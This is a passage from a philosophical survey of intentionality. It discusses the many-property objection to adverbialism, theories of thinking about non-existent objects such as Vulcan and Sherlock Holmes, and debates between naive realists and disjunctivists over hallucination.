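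Grzankowski suggests that adverbialists might do better to compare the step from "red-square thought" to "red thought" with the step from "bachelor" to "unmarried". Perhaps a red-square thought is a red thought by definition. Nobody would then have to think anything more specific than they do. But he notes that this would still be a brute fact, whereas someone who holds that thinking is a relation can explain it: a red square is a red thing, so anyone who thinks of a red square thinks of a red thing. Egan likewise calls Kriegel's determinables "problematically brute" unless they derive from relations among external things. D'Ambrosio doubts that we could know about the entailments if the fused adverbs had no structure, because we can draw the right conclusions from long, unfamiliar reports of experience.

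### Whether other theories do better

According to D'Ambrosio, many of adverbialism's rivals face the same problem. Mark Johnston, for instance, holds that a person who hallucinates is aware of a complex of properties that nothing in front of them has. On his view we might describe experience A like this:

Senses(Mary, λxλy[Red(x) ∧ Square(x) ∧ Green(y) ∧ Triangular(y) ∧ Beside(x, y)])

Everything after "Mary" names one complex property, being a red square and a green triangle side by side. The letters x and y match each colour to its shape, so the formula differs from the one for experience B. But it does not explain why Mary must sense something red. We could also write "Mary lacks a comfortable pillow" as a relation between Mary and the property of being a comfortable pillow. That property includes being a pillow, yet Mary may lack a comfortable pillow and still have an uncomfortable one.

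So whether we can drop "comfortable" or "long" depends on the verb. Johnston needs a rule about sensing, and D'Ambrosio offers him the same one he gives the adverbialist. He thinks the rule is also needed by Pautz and by Susanna Schellenberg, who holds that the content of a hallucination has gaps where objects would be. He also uses the point against Bourget, who said that the form of our reports makes inferences about experience valid. D'Ambrosio agrees about inferences to "something", such as from "John wants a big dog" to "there is something John wants", but no general rule of form lets us drop an adjective.

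In *The Significance of the Many Property Problem* (2022), Crane and Grzankowski extend the argument to every leading theory of perception. Many philosophers think that an experience is a relation to a proposition, in Mary's case the proposition that there is a red square beside a green triangle. This proposition entails that there is something red, but it also entails that there is something red *and* that 2 + 2 = 4, which is not part of anyone's visual experience. Other attitudes don't extend to everything their propositions entail either. A host may hope that Henry and Craig will both come to a party without hoping that Henry will, because the host would rather have neither of them than Henry alone. So defenders of the theory have to identify which entailments between propositions also hold between experiences.

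Naive realists say that someone who sees a real red square is related to the square itself. But the square has microscopic properties that nobody experiences, so naive realists must say which of its properties appear. Sense-data have no such hidden properties, because they are supposed to have exactly the qualities they appear to have. Crane and Grzankowski reply that we can work out which qualities a sense-datum has only from facts about which qualities a person experiences together. Following McGinn, they call such facts *laws of appearance*. They conclude that all the theories take these laws for granted, so the many-property problem is not by itself a good reason to reject adverbialism or to choose among the other theories.

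This seems right about propositions and ordinary objects, but less than fair to the sense-datum theory. If there is something red and square that Mary senses, then by elementary logic there is something red that she senses. We don't need a special rule for the verb "senses". The theory does assume the phenomenal principle, which is open to question, but every inference of the kind Jackson had in mind follows from that single general assumption. Jackson defended sense-data in his 1977 book, so his objection gave some support to his own view.

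Naive realists can use the same logic when Mary sees a real square, but it shows only that she sees a red thing, not that anything looks red to her. In Bourget's example, the searcher in infrared goggles saw a pink elephant that looked green.

### What makes the two experiences different

Gow (2023), in *Beyond adverbialism*, thinks that Jackson's objection and the replies to it have concentrated too much on the adverbs. We can direct the objection at the adverbialist's account of what experiences are. If an experience is a way the subject is, the adverbialist must explain how Mary differs between experience A and experience B. If she has one feature for each colour and one for each shape, she has the same four features both times, whatever words we use to report them. Gow argues that the existing replies do not meet this challenge, and she sketches a new non-relational theory that she thinks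 can.

Her challenge to D'Ambrosio is serious. He says the two experiences differ in what it would take for them to succeed, and he treats this difference as defining what kinds of perceiving they are. But we can still ask why experience A would succeed if Mary saw a red square and not if she saw a green one. When John searches for a dragon, his plans help explain what would count as success, but Mary has no such plan when she hallucinates. The experiences also differ in what they are like for her now, and it is hard to believe that this difference consists in what she would see in other situations.

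Egan deliberately leaves the question open. On her theory, we place an experience in a system of likenesses and differences without saying what about the experience gives it that place. She adds that no philosophical theory explains why an experience has the character it does. That may be true, but an adverbialist who claims that experience is not a relation has to say something about the structure of experience.

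One possible answer is that a sensing has parts. A pianist may play high notes loudly with one hand and low notes softly with the other, and the next evening play the high notes softly and the low notes loudly. On both evenings the playing is high, low, loud and soft. The performances differ in which part is loud, and we can say this without supposing that loudness is an object the pianist plays. Similarly, Experience A might have one part that is a sensing of red and of a square, and another that is a sensing of green and of a triangle.

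This is a version of the earlier suggestion that Mary senses twice, and the adverbialist still has to explain what the parts are. We can tell the parts of the pianist's performance apart by looking at the hands and the keys. The adverbialist needs to tell the parts of a sensing apart without relying on the shapes Mary seems to see, perhaps by using the processes in her brain. The parts must also stand in some relation that corresponds to being beside. But they would not be sense-data, because they are neither red nor square and Mary does not sense them.

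Jackson's objection therefore refutes any version of adverbialism that treats an experience as only a collection of separate features, one for each quality that appears. But it does not show that the structure that groups those qualities must belong to an object of the experience rather than to the experience itself.

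## Thinking of what does not exist

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet between Mercury and the sun was disturbing Mercury's orbit, and he named it Vulcan. There is no such planet. Yet Le Verrier was certainly thinking of Vulcan. It is hard to explain how, because these three claims are each plausible but cannot all be true:

1. Thinking of something is a relation to it.
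2. A relation requires that the things it relates exist.
3. We sometimes think of things that do not exist.

If thinking of Vulcan was a relation to Vulcan, and relations hold only between things that exist, then Vulcan existed. Crane and Kriegel both state the puzzle in much this way. Marchesi (2021), in *A Radical Relationist Solution to the Problem of Intentional Inexistence*, traces it to Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates argues that anyone who holds an opinion of what is not holds an opinion of nothing, and so holds no opinion at all.

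The main positions differ in which claim they give up.

| Claim given up | What Le Verrier's thought of Vulcan was |
|---|---|
| We think of things that do not exist | A thought about nothing |
| A relation requires that its relata exist | A relation to Vulcan, a planet that does not exist |
| Thinking of something is a relation to it | A relation to something else that does exist, such as a property (the abstract contents view) |
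| Thinking of something is a relation to it | A way of thinking, with no relatum (the aspect view, including Kriegel's adverbialism) |

Reinhardt Grossmann observes in *The Fourth Way* that philosophers who treat thinking as a relation have to explain how it can have an object that does not exist, while those who deny that it is a relation have to explain how a thought is directed at anything.

### Thoughts about nothing

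The naive view takes thoughts to be relations to ordinary things. Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue considers the defence that Le Verrier's thought was perhaps about nothing, because its supposed object did not exist. The view faces what they call the *inventory problem*, which is that the world does not contain enough ordinary things to supply the contents of all our thoughts.

Thinking that Santa Claus is jolly is plainly different from thinking that Pegasus is jolly, even though neither exists. The two thoughts also lead to different conclusions. A child who believes Santa Claus is coming tonight will expect presents and may hang up a stocking, but a child who expects Pegasus has no reason to do either. If the content of both thoughts were only that they are about nothing, they would have the same content.

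Such thoughts also seem to be of the same kind as thoughts about real things. In 1846 Le Verrier inferred from the irregular motion of Uranus that there was another planet beyond it, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. He reasoned about Vulcan in the same way, and he could not have told by introspection which of the two planets was real. Bourget and Mendelovici think it would be ad hoc to say that the two thoughts have different natures just to save the naive view. Their argument is not conclusive, because things that seem alike can differ in nature, as a banknote and a good forgery do. But even someone who thinks the two thoughts differ in nature has to say what the content of the thought of Vulcan is, and answering "nothing" would not distinguish it from a thought of Pegasus.

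C. D. Broad wrote that if "dragons do not exist" is true, it cannot be about dragons, since there are none for it to be about. Richard Cartwright objected that when we tell children that Santa Claus does not exist, they expect to hear the truth about Santa Claus. Crane (2011), in *What is the Problem of Non-Existence?*, agrees with Cartwright about the ordinary meaning of "about". He adds that anyone who reserves the word for real things will need another word, such as "represents", for what a thought of Pegasus does. The puzzle can then be restated using that word.

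### One planet thought of in two ways, and no boat in particular

There are also too few ordinary things to account for some thoughts about what does exist. Chisholm's tests for intentional phenomena concerned sentences, but Bourget and Mendelovici point out that mental states themselves have corresponding features.

The thought that Hesperus is shining and the thought that Phosphorus is shining seem to have different contents, but there is only one planet, Venus, to be the content of both.

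Or suppose that Ann wants a boat, but no boat in particular. Boats exist, but none of them is the one she wants. Every real boat has an exact length, while Ann may not have thought about length at all. Anscombe made a similar point: she could think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, but she could not hit a man without hitting one of some particular height. Crane gives the example of wanting a glass of burgundy but no specific glass. He says that what he wants is in a way indeterminate, though he does not want an indeterminate glass.

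If thinking and wanting are always relations to their objects, there should be something for Ann to be related to. A boat without any definite length might do, if we can make sense of such an object, as Alexius Meinong thought we could.

### Meinong's objects

Meinong (1853–1920), a student of Brentano, held that every thought has an object, even if that object does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexius Meinong* describes his theory of objects, published in 1904, as covering both objects that exist and objects that do not.

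Meinong's basic principle is that an object's "so-being", meaning what it is like, is independent of whether it exists. The golden mountain is golden and a mountain, even though it does not exist. Meinong can therefore agree with Kriegel that there is no instance of roundness without something round, and no relation without relata, while denying only that the round thing or the relata must exist.

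As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* (2006) explains, the original theory provides an object for every set of properties. If G is being golden and M is being a mountain, the golden mountain is:

ιx∀F(Fx ↔ (F = G ∨ F = M))

The golden mountain is the object with exactly two properties, being golden and being a mountain, so it has no height. Meinong called such objects *incomplete* and held that none of them could exist, since every existing mountain has some definite height.

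The theory makes the sentence "There is something I am thinking of, and it does not exist" straightforwardly true. Terence Parsons, who revived the theory in 1980, uses "∃" for "there is" and a separate predicate, "E!", for "exists". The sentence then becomes:

∃x(ThinkingOf(I, x) ∧ ¬E!x)

The theory does less well with Ann's boat. If she wants the incomplete boat, which has no length, then she wants something that could not exist. Yet a boatbuilder could easily give her what she wants, and any boat he gave her would have a length.

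### Russell's objections

Bertrand Russell pointed out that by Meinong's principle there is an object that is both round and square, and therefore both round and not round. Meinong answered that the law of contradiction holds only for things that exist. Nothing round and square could exist, so no existing thing breaks the law. Russell accepted this answer but then found an example it does not cover.

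If there is an object for every set of properties, then there is one that is golden, a mountain and existent. But if it is existent, it exists, and no golden mountain exists. This time Meinong cannot say that the laws of logic fail for what does not exist, because the theory implies that the mountain does exist. Meinong later said that the existent golden mountain has only a "watered-down" existence, which differs from really existing. But if we may use any properties to specify an object, we can specify one with the full kind of existence.

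Priest (2024), in *Actual Properties of Fictional Objects*, traces the trouble to the principle that whatever we characterise as being a certain way really is that way. Without restrictions, this principle proves anything at all:

1. Take any statement B, such as "The moon is made of cheese".
2. Let t be a thing x such that x = x and B.
3. By the principle, t = t and B.
4. Therefore B.

So someone who believes in non-existent objects cannot say that these objects have all the properties we think of them as having. Russell avoided such objects by taking "Pegasus does not exist" to mean only that there is not exactly one winged horse of a certain description. But the same method takes "The Greeks worshipped Zeus" to mean that exactly one god of a certain description exists and that the Greeks worshipped him. This claim is false because there was no such god, even though the original sentence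 is true.

### Parsons and Priest

Parsons allows only some properties, which he calls *nuclear*, to determine an object. Examples are being golden, being a mountain and kicking Socrates. He calls existing, being possible, being fictional and being thought about by Meinong *extranuclear*. In his theory, there is an object for every set of nuclear properties, but existence is extranuclear, so we cannot bring a mountain into existence by including existence in its description. Being thought of is also extranuclear, so thinking of an object does not change which object it is.

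Priest complains that nobody has defined the distinction between nuclear and extranuclear properties, and that its defenders list examples and hope readers will understand. He also thinks it leads to false claims about real places. If Sherlock Holmes really has the nuclear properties that the stories give him, as Parsons holds, then a detective lived at 221B Baker Street, but none ever did. Arthur Conan Doyle did not change the meaning of "Baker Street" when he wrote his stories, which counts against the reply that Holmes lived on a fictional counterpart of the street.

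Priest instead restricts the worlds in which objects have their properties. He supposes that there are many worlds besides the actual one. Some are ways things could have been, and others, the impossible worlds, are ways things could not have been. Every world has the same objects, but different objects exist in different worlds. Holmes is a detective in the worlds that fit Doyle's stories, but not in the actual world. The round square is round and square only in impossible worlds. The proof about the moon now fails at step 3, because it follows only that t has the property in the worlds we imagined when we characterised it.

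Priest has therefore given up much of Meinong's principle. In the actual world the round square is neither round nor square, since anything round must exist. Holmes does have some properties in the actual world. He is identical to himself, he does not exist, Priest has thought about him, and he never kicked Gladstone. But it is not clear whether he is actually right-handed or lives in Beijing. Priest considers six ways of answering such questions without endorsing any. One is that there is a fact that nobody could discover, and another is that these claims are neither true nor false.

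Priest uses "there is" and "exists" to mean the same thing, so he would reword the test sentence as "I am thinking of something, and it does not exist". In his logic, "some" does not imply existence. Ordinary English gives him some support. As Crane notes, we can truly say that some characters in *War and Peace* existed and some did not.

On Parsons's view, Holmes is a detective, which can help explain why thinking of Holmes is thinking of a detective. Priest's view avoids the trouble about Baker Street, but on his view Holmes is not a detective, at least not in the actual world. So if Ann thinks of Holmes as a detective, that is because of how she represents him, not because of what he is actually like. It is then less clear why we need Holmes as well as her way of representing him.

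### Whether relations need existing relata

Kriegel thinks that nobody can stand in a relation to a non-existent object, even if such objects make sense. He argues that it would be odd if thinking were the only relation that allowed this. Marchesi, who believes that all thoughts are relations to what they are about, replies that many other relations allow it too. For example, unicorns are bigger than mice and different from centaurs.

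Kriegel had already considered such examples. He says that "lions are smaller than dragons" is short for "if there were dragons, lions would be smaller than them". We cannot treat "Eva is thinking of a dragon" this way, because Eva is thinking of one now, not merely in some situation where there are dragons. Marchesi objects that Kriegel gives "smaller than" a special meaning only when it suits his theory, and argues that the two sentences deserve the same treatment because both report how things actually are.

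We can also understand such comparisons without giving "smaller than" a second meaning, as comparing a lion's size with the size that dragons have according to the stories. If so, the examples do not show that lions stand in a relation to dragons. But Kriegel has not proved his general rule either. As Priest remarked in an earlier work, we cannot infer that all relations require existing relata from the fact that hitting does. Each side has an intuition about what a relation is, and it seems better to ask whether non-existent objects help to explain our thoughts.

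Marchesi's treatment of Hesperus suggests that non-existent objects may not help much in telling thoughts apart. According to Marchesi, anyone who thinks about Hesperus also thinks about Phosphorus, because they are the same planet, Venus. But a person can have the thought "Hesperus" without having the thought "Phosphorus", and Marchesi regards these as two different relations to Venus. This is a reasonable account of how two thoughts can have the same object. But if thoughts with the same object can differ in this way, then thoughts of Santa Claus and of Pegasus might too, and we would not need two non-existent objects to tell them apart.

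Marchesi deals with unspecific thoughts similarly. Someone who thinks about a German thinks about one with eyes of some particular colour, even if their thought is just "a German". But then there should be an answer to which German they are thinking about, and often there isn't. The same is true of Ann's boat.

### A relation with only one term

Brentano's suggestion of 1911, that thinking is "quasi-relational" because only the thinker need exist, offers a way to avoid non-existent objects.

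Philosophers disagree about which of the three claims Brentano meant to give up. Marchesi counts the later Brentano among those who believed that some relations do not require both terms to exist. But Brentano's own word suggests that thinking is not really a relation. The disagreement may be largely about the word "relation". If the thinker exists and there is no further object of any kind, it makes little difference whether we call the thinking a relation with a missing term or something that merely resembles a relation.

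Brentano explained the resemblance between thinking and relations with two examples. When I think of someone who loves flowers, I think of the person directly and of the flowers indirectly. Similarly, when I think of someone taller than Caius, I think of that person directly and of Caius indirectly. This is a resemblance between our *descriptions* of thinkers and our descriptions of things that stand in relations. It may explain why we describe thinking in relational language, but it doesn't explain what about Le Verrier made his thought a thought of Vulcan.

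Brentano can accept the sentence "There is something I am thinking of, and it does not exist" only if its first half describes the thinker. On that reading, I am thinking in a certain way, and anyone who denies that the thing exists is right. But "it" has nothing to refer back to, so he still needs to explain how the whole sentence can be true.

### Crane on truths about what does not exist

Crane agrees that thinking of something need not be a relation to it, but he accepts the test sentence as it stands. He regards it as a truism that some of the things we think about exist and others do not. He also thinks the world contains only what exists. For him, the real difficulty is explaining how there can be truths about Vulcan or Pegasus if truths depend on what the world is like.

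Crane does not try to solve the problem of thinking about what does not exist by describing a special sort of entity. He thinks that calling something an intentional object does not describe its nature, so Vulcan and Neptune need not have anything in common except that Le Verrier thought about both. In his view, Meinong and the philosophers who say that intentional objects are always ordinary existing things both wrongly assume that an intentional object must be an entity of some kind.

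Crane contrasts non-existent objects with the lands that explorers crossed the oceans to investigate. The explorers thought there was something out there and wanted to know what it was really like. People wonder what non-existent things are like only because people have thought or talked about them.

Crane separates aboutness from *reference*, which he takes to be a relation between a word or thought and an existing thing. Le Verrier's thoughts of Neptune and Vulcan were each about a planet, but only his thoughts of Neptune referred to one. The sentence "Le Verrier thought about Vulcan" has two places, one for the thinker and one for what he thought about, but Crane denies that a sentence with two places must report a relation.

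According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crane explains truths about non-existent things by pointing to things that do exist:

- Vulcan was a planet postulated by Le Verrier because of what Le Verrier did in 1859.
- Sherlock Holmes is more famous than the police officer Sir Ian Blair because more people have heard of Holmes.
- Pegasus is a mythical horse because there is a myth that represents him as one. But it is not true that Pegasus is a horse.

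Crane admits that he has no single account that covers every such truth. This is not a serious objection, because claims about fame and claims about mythology need not be true for the same sort of reason. A more serious problem is that his explanations rely on aboutness. Le Verrier postulated *Vulcan* in 1859, and the people who have heard of Holmes have heard stories about *Holmes*. Crane may have shown that truths about non-existent things need no special entities, but only if we already understand how thoughts and stories can be about such things.

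According to Marchesi, Crane earlier held that every thought is a relation to a content, which is the way the thought presents its object. The content always exists, even when the object does not. Marchesi thinks this is needlessly complicated, because a thought of Neptune then involves both a relation to a content and a relation to the planet. But we need something like the content to distinguish thinking of Hesperus from thinking of Phosphorus. The remaining question is whether this content is an entity the thinker is related to or a feature of the thinker's state, and Crane's view of intentional objects is compatible with either answer.

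Voltolini (2006), in *Are there (nonexistent) intentionalia?*, finds a tension in Crane's view because Crane uses non-existent objects to tell mental states apart while also trying to do without them. Crane could reply that he tells the states apart by their contents, but this reply has to allow for people who think of the same thing in different ways.

### Two people thinking of the same detective

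Suppose Ann has read all of Doyle's stories about Sherlock Holmes, while Ben has only seen a film and wrongly believes that Holmes was a police officer. Both are thinking of Holmes. Clara, who has never heard of Holmes, is not thinking of him when she invents a detective who happens to have every trait Doyle gave Holmes.

If all three are thinking of nothing, we cannot explain why Ann and Ben are thinking of the same detective and Clara is not. Brentano's view also has trouble explaining this, because it can appeal only to the three thinkers and the similarities between them, and Clara's thought may be much more like Ann's than Ben's is.

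Meinong can say that Ann and Ben are related to the same non-existent object. But his theory supplies an object for every set of properties, including the set Ben has in mind. If those properties determined which object he was thinking of, Ben would be thinking of a different detective from Ann, while Clara and Ann might be thinking of the same one. Parsons could answer that the properties in Doyle's stories determine which object Holmes is, so Ben's mistake doesn't matter. But Parsons would still have to explain why Ben's thought is about that object rather than the one that matches Ben's beliefs.

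Priest would say that Ann and Ben are both thinking of the object that Doyle picked out. But it is hard to tell Priest's objects apart. Connolly (2024), in *Modal Meinongianism doesn't exist*, argues that Priest's theory cannot rule out that Emma Woodhouse, the heroine of Jane Austen's *Emma*, is identical to Batman. Priest cannot distinguish them by saying that Emma lives in the village of Highbury and Batman does not, because on his theory she lives there only in the worlds that fit Austen's novel. If Emma is Batman, then Batman lives in Highbury in those worlds too, and nothing in the novel contradicts this.

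Crane similarly complains that, for non-existent entities in general, we have no idea what makes two people think of the same one. But he needs an answer too. He says two people's thoughts have the same intentional object when they are thinking of the same thing, which does not tell us when two people are thinking of the same thing.

The obvious difference between Ben and Clara is that Ben's thought comes from Doyle's stories, by way of the film, and Clara's does not. Parsons and Priest could use this history to explain why Ben is thinking of the right non-existent object. But Crane can use it without supposing that there is such an object, because Doyle, the stories and the film all exist. If the history already explains why Ann and Ben are thinking of the same detective, saying that they also stand in a relation to him adds nothing to the explanation.

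A shared history is not always enough, though. The stories about Santa Claus go back to Saint Nicholas, a real bishop of the fourth century, but a child waiting for Santa Claus is not thinking of a bishop. The legend changed so much that at some point people were thinking of someone else. To say when that happened, we would need to know how people's conception of him changed, as well as where it came from.

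## Real things as parts of experiences and thoughts

Thoughts of Vulcan show that a mental state can be about something that does not exist, but some mental states may still require their objects to exist. Ann can think of a cup when there is no cup, but perhaps a real cup must be there for her to have the experience of *seeing* one, or the thought she expresses by pointing and saying "that cup".

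Naive realists say that when Ann sees a cup, the cup is a *constituent* of her experience. Ben is a constituent of his tennis match with Ann in this sense. He is part of the match, unlike the organiser, who only helps to bring it about, and that match could not have taken place without him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009), John Campbell thinks that seeing is a relation between a person, an object and a standpoint, because we always see a thing from somewhere. On this view, what Ann's experience is like depends on what the cup itself is like from where she sits. Unlike a sense-datum, the cup is something that other people can see and pick up.

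### How experience seems, and what it lets us think

M. G. F. Martin defends naive realism because he thinks it best describes how experience seems to us. When Ann attends to what her experience is like, she finds herself attending to the cup and its colour. Her experience also seems to establish that a cup is there, and it still seems to do so even if she becomes convinced that she is hallucinating. Both facts are easy to explain if the cup is part of the experience.

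Intentionalists, who hold that an experience represents the world as being a certain way, can explain both facts too. They can say that Ann finds the cup because her experience represents it, and that her experience seems to settle the matter because such states normally control what we believe.

Martin tries to decide between these explanations by considering visualisation. He holds that to visualise an apple is to imagine seeing one. If seeing an apple were only a state that represents an apple, imagining it should leave open whether the imagined scene contains an apple, just as we can imagine someone believing that it is raining without imagining rain. But Martin thinks that anyone who visualises an apple imagines a scene with an apple in it. Critics such as Paul Noordhof and Tyler Burge doubt that to visualise something is to imagine seeing it. It seems possible to picture an orchard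 that nobody is looking at, and then we picture trees, not anyone's experience of them.

Even if Martin is right about visualising, he has shown only how experiences seem, and he agrees that hallucinations seem to have real objects when they do not. He argues that naive realists attribute fewer mistakes to introspection, since they hold that it is misleading only about some experiences, while their opponents hold that it is misleading about all of them. This advantage is modest, because if introspection is unreliable, finding that some of its results could be true does not make it much more credible.

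Campbell argues instead from our ability to think about particular things. Ann looks at the cup and thinks "That is chipped". She knows which cup she means, and she reasons that it will still be chipped after she shuts it in the cupboard. Campbell thinks that her experience gives her this knowledge and justifies the reasoning. If the experience were a conceptual representation of the cup, it would presuppose the ability to think about the cup, which is what we are trying to explain. He doubts that a more primitive representation could explain this ability at all. He concludes that the experience must put her in contact with the cup itself.

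Schellenberg (2016), in *Perceptual Particularity*, describes how an opponent could answer arguments of this kind. The opponent could say that Ann's experience represents only that there is a white cup in front of her, and that her thought is about this particular cup because it caused the experience. Similarly, a detective who finds a footprint can think about the man who left it, even though the print shows only the shape of his boot. But the detective thinks of the man as whoever left *this* print, and Campbell can ask how the detective is able to think of the print.

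John McDowell is motivated by a problem about knowledge. If seeing a cup gives Ann only what a hallucination would also give her, her reason for believing that the cup is there seems no better than a hallucinator's. McDowell replies that when it appears to Ann that there is a cup, either this is a mere appearance or the fact that there is a cup is manifest to her. In the second case, the fact itself is her reason. Crispin Wright objects that a sceptic can still ask what entitles her to think that she is in the second case. One could also hold that her reason is the same in both cases and that knowledge requires something more, such as properly working eyes.

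### The argument from hallucination

Howard Robinson gave the main argument against these views. In a form directed at Ann's cup, it runs as follows.

1. When Ann sees the cup, light from it sets off certain processes in her brain.
2. In principle, a scientist could set off the same processes with no cup present. Ann would then hallucinate a cup, and introspection would not tell her that she was not seeing one.
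3. The hallucination does not have a cup as a constituent.
4. Experiences with the same immediate cause in the brain are experiences of the same kind.
5. So seeing the cup and hallucinating it are experiences of the same kind.
6. Since an experience of this kind can occur without a cup, having a cup as a constituent is no part of what it is to have the experience that Ann has when she sees one.

The argument allows a hallucination to be awareness of a sense-datum, a relation to something abstract or no relation at all, provided that it contains no cup. The last step does not strictly prove that Ann's experience lacks the cup, because a thing can have a constituent that other things of its kind lack, as one salad may contain walnuts. But this would not help naive realists much, because they want the cup to explain what the experience is like, and an experience of the same kind can be like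 that without any cup.

Most naive realists therefore reject the fourth premise. They are *disjunctivists*, who deny that seeing a cup and hallucinating one are experiences of the same fundamental kind. Siegel, in *Indiscriminability and the Phenomenal*, calls the opposing view the common-kind theory. The name "disjunctivism" comes from J. M. Hinton's 1967 proposal that "I seem to see a cup" means only that *either* I see a cup *or* I am having the illusion of seeing one. On this account, the report does not describe an event common to both cases.

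Hinton's wording proves less than he hoped, because a disjunction can describe a single kind of thing. Paul Snowdon's example is "a number that is either 2 or an odd prime", which applies to exactly the prime numbers. Hinton does better when he asks why two experiences that a person confuses must have a common nature, since Ann's failure to notice a difference between them is not the same as her noticing that they are alike.

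But the fourth premise concerns causes, so disjunctivists also need to explain how the same brain processes could result in different kinds of experience. They can say that the processes are not sufficient for seeing, because the cup must also be part of the seeing, not just an earlier cause of it. Similarly, the same kick may send a ball between the same posts in a match and in practice, but it scores a goal only in the match. The two sides disagree about whether experiences are like goals. Many people find it hard to believe that they are, because scoring a goal plainly depends on more than the player, whereas what it is like for Ann to see a cup seems to be a fact about Ann.

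### Whether the cup has anything left to explain

A second version of the argument does not need the fourth premise. Seeing the cup may require more than processes in Ann's brain, just as a goal requires a match as well as a ball passing between two posts. But a hallucination requires only the right brain processes, and these also occur when she sees the cup. So whatever kind of event the hallucination is, an event of that kind also happens when she sees the cup. A disjunctivist might answer that hallucinating also requires the *absence* of a cup, but this gives only a negative description of the hallucination.

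Martin himself recognised a difficulty for naive realists. If the shared event explains what the hallucination is like, it should also explain what seeing is like, leaving nothing for the cup to explain. Philosophers say that the shared event *screens off* the cup. Similarly, if a pill puts a man to sleep every night, whether or not anyone sings to him, we do not need the lullaby to explain why he slept on a night when somebody sang.

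Martin replies that the hallucination has no positive character of its own. If its cause in the brain matches that of seeing a cup, what it is like consists only in Ann's being unable to tell it by introspection from seeing a cup. This is also true of seeing a cup, so the two still share this property. But Martin argues that the shared property cannot screen off the cup, because its effects depend on the effects of seeing a cup. Similarly, a guest may bite into a wax pear because he cannot tell it from a real one, but this explains the bite only because people eat real pears.

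The wax pear also shows why the reply is hard to accept. The guest cannot tell it from a real pear because its own shape and colour are like a pear's. A hallucination, as Martin describes it, has no such features of its own to explain why it cannot be told apart from seeing. Yet someone who has only hallucinated a rock flying towards them seems to know what it is like to see one, and it is hard to understand how they could learn this from an experience that is merely indistinguishable from seeing one.

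The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two further objections from Siegel. A dog can presumably hallucinate, but it cannot introspect, so its hallucination can hardly consist in being indistinguishable by introspection from seeing something. People might also have experiences of impossible scenes, such as those in M. C. Escher's pictures. Nobody could see a staircase that rises all the way round and ends where it began, so an experience of one cannot be indistinguishable from seeing one.

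Some philosophers avoid the difficulty by accepting that seeing and hallucinating have the same conscious character, but holding that seeing has other mental features that require a real object. They give up Martin's reason for thinking that seeing requires a real object, but they may keep McDowell's, since the cup can still explain what Ann knows even if it does not explain how things look to her. Campbell's argument is harder for them to keep, because he thinks that the cup makes thought about it possible by giving the experience its character.

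### Two earbuds

Suppose a white earbud is lying on the table and, while Ann blinks, someone swaps it for another exactly like it. Bourget and Mendelovici call the first one "Earb" and its replacement "Bearb". Ann doesn't notice the swap. Has the content of her experience changed?

One character in the dialogue says that it has not, because Ann cannot tell from her experience which earbud is there, so neither earbud is part of what the experience represents. Saying otherwise would be like saying that her experience represents something as square when she cannot tell whether it represents a square thing or a round one. It does seem to her that a particular thing is there, but this requires only that she represent that there is *some* particular thing of that shape, which is true whichever earbud is there. The other character says that her experience was of Earb and its own particular whiteness.

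Bourget gives another argument for the first answer. Two exactly similar red balls are presumably made distinct by something like the matter they are made of, the paths they have taken through space or where they came from. To experience one ball rather than the other, a person would have to experience whatever makes them distinct, and people find nothing of the sort when they introspect.

This assumes that an experience can be of Earb only by showing what sets Earb apart. A photograph of one identical twin is of her and not her sister, though nothing in the picture shows which twin she is. Bourget could agree, and reply that the photograph is of her because she stood in front of the camera, which is separate from how it depicts her. He is concerned with what corresponds in experience to how it depicts her.

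Martin, in *Particular Thoughts & Singular Thought*, discusses two rubber ducks, Huey and Dewey, from the same production line. He distinguishes an experience's *phenomenal character*, which it shares with any experience exactly like it, from its *phenomenal nature*, which belongs to that one unrepeatable event and includes the duck it presents. When we ask whether two experiences are alike, we ignore which things they involve, just as an inspector who finds the same stain on both ducks ignores which duck is which. An experience of Huey and an experience of Dewey could therefore have exactly the same character. Martin's distinction lets us consistently hold that particular things are parts of experiences, but we still need a reason to think that they are.

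Martin finds some evidence in cases where an experience is right by luck. Ann looks through a rose-tinted prism. There is a pink candle straight ahead of her and a white one to the right. Because of the prism, she sees the white candle, but it looks pink and straight ahead. If her experience represents only that there is a pink candle straight ahead, it is correct. Without the tint, it would look to her as if a white candle were straight ahead, which is false, but in one way her experience would be better, because it would get the colour of the candle she sees right. We can say this only by referring to that candle. Martin concedes that the case is not conclusive, because his opponents can say that we are then judging the experience together with its cause, and not just by what it is like.

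Much of the disagreement is thus about what content is supposed to explain. If it is supposed to explain how things seem to Ann, her failure to notice the swap is good evidence that the content has not changed. But if content is supposed to determine which thing must be white for her experience to be correct, it can change without her being able to tell.

### General and particular elements together

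Some philosophers try to explain both what stays the same and what changes when the object of an experience is swapped for another. Burge compares the content of an experience to a sentence containing the word "that". The sentence "That is white" has the same meaning whichever earbud someone points to, but the pointing determines which earbud has to be white for the sentence to be true. On this account, Ann's experience has the same content before and after the swap, and only the conditions under which it is correct change.

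Schellenberg combines the two elements differently. She separates an experience's *seeming* to be of a particular thing, which is true of hallucinations as well, from its having a particular thing as a constituent. Because the first does not show the second, she does not argue from introspection. She argues in four steps:

1. To see Earb, Ann must single it out from its surroundings.
2. Her perceptual state then consists at least partly in her singling out Earb.
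3. If it consists in her singling out Earb, Earb itself is a constituent of it.
4. So when Ann sees Earb, Earb is a constituent of her perceptual state.

Ann singles things out by using capacities such as the ability to tell white from other colours. These capacities are general, since she can use them on any white thing, but their function is to single out particular things.

| Account of content | Seeing Earb | Seeing Bearb | Hallucinating an earbud |
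|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly general | There is a white earbud there | The same | The same |
| Wholly singular | Earb is white | Bearb is white | No content of this type |
| Like a sentence with "that" | "That is white", correct if Earb is white | "That is white", correct if Bearb is white | "That is white", with nothing for "that" to pick out |
| General capacities with singular results | Earb fills a place in the content | Bearb fills the same place | The place is empty |

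The third step of Schellenberg's argument is doubtful. An objector compares perception to an automated boot factory, which works the same way whichever pair it is making. Perhaps, likewise, only the capacities Ann uses matter to her state, and not the thing she uses them on. Schellenberg replies that each pair of boots is made of the particular leather the machines worked on. But not everything a process produces contains what the process worked on. A visitor who passes through a turnstile moves the counter up by one, but the visitor is not part of the reading, which would have been the same for anyone else. Schellenberg's argument shows that perceiving is an activity directed at particular things. She needs something more to show that those things are part of the resulting state, as the leather is part of the boots.

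### Thoughts that need their objects

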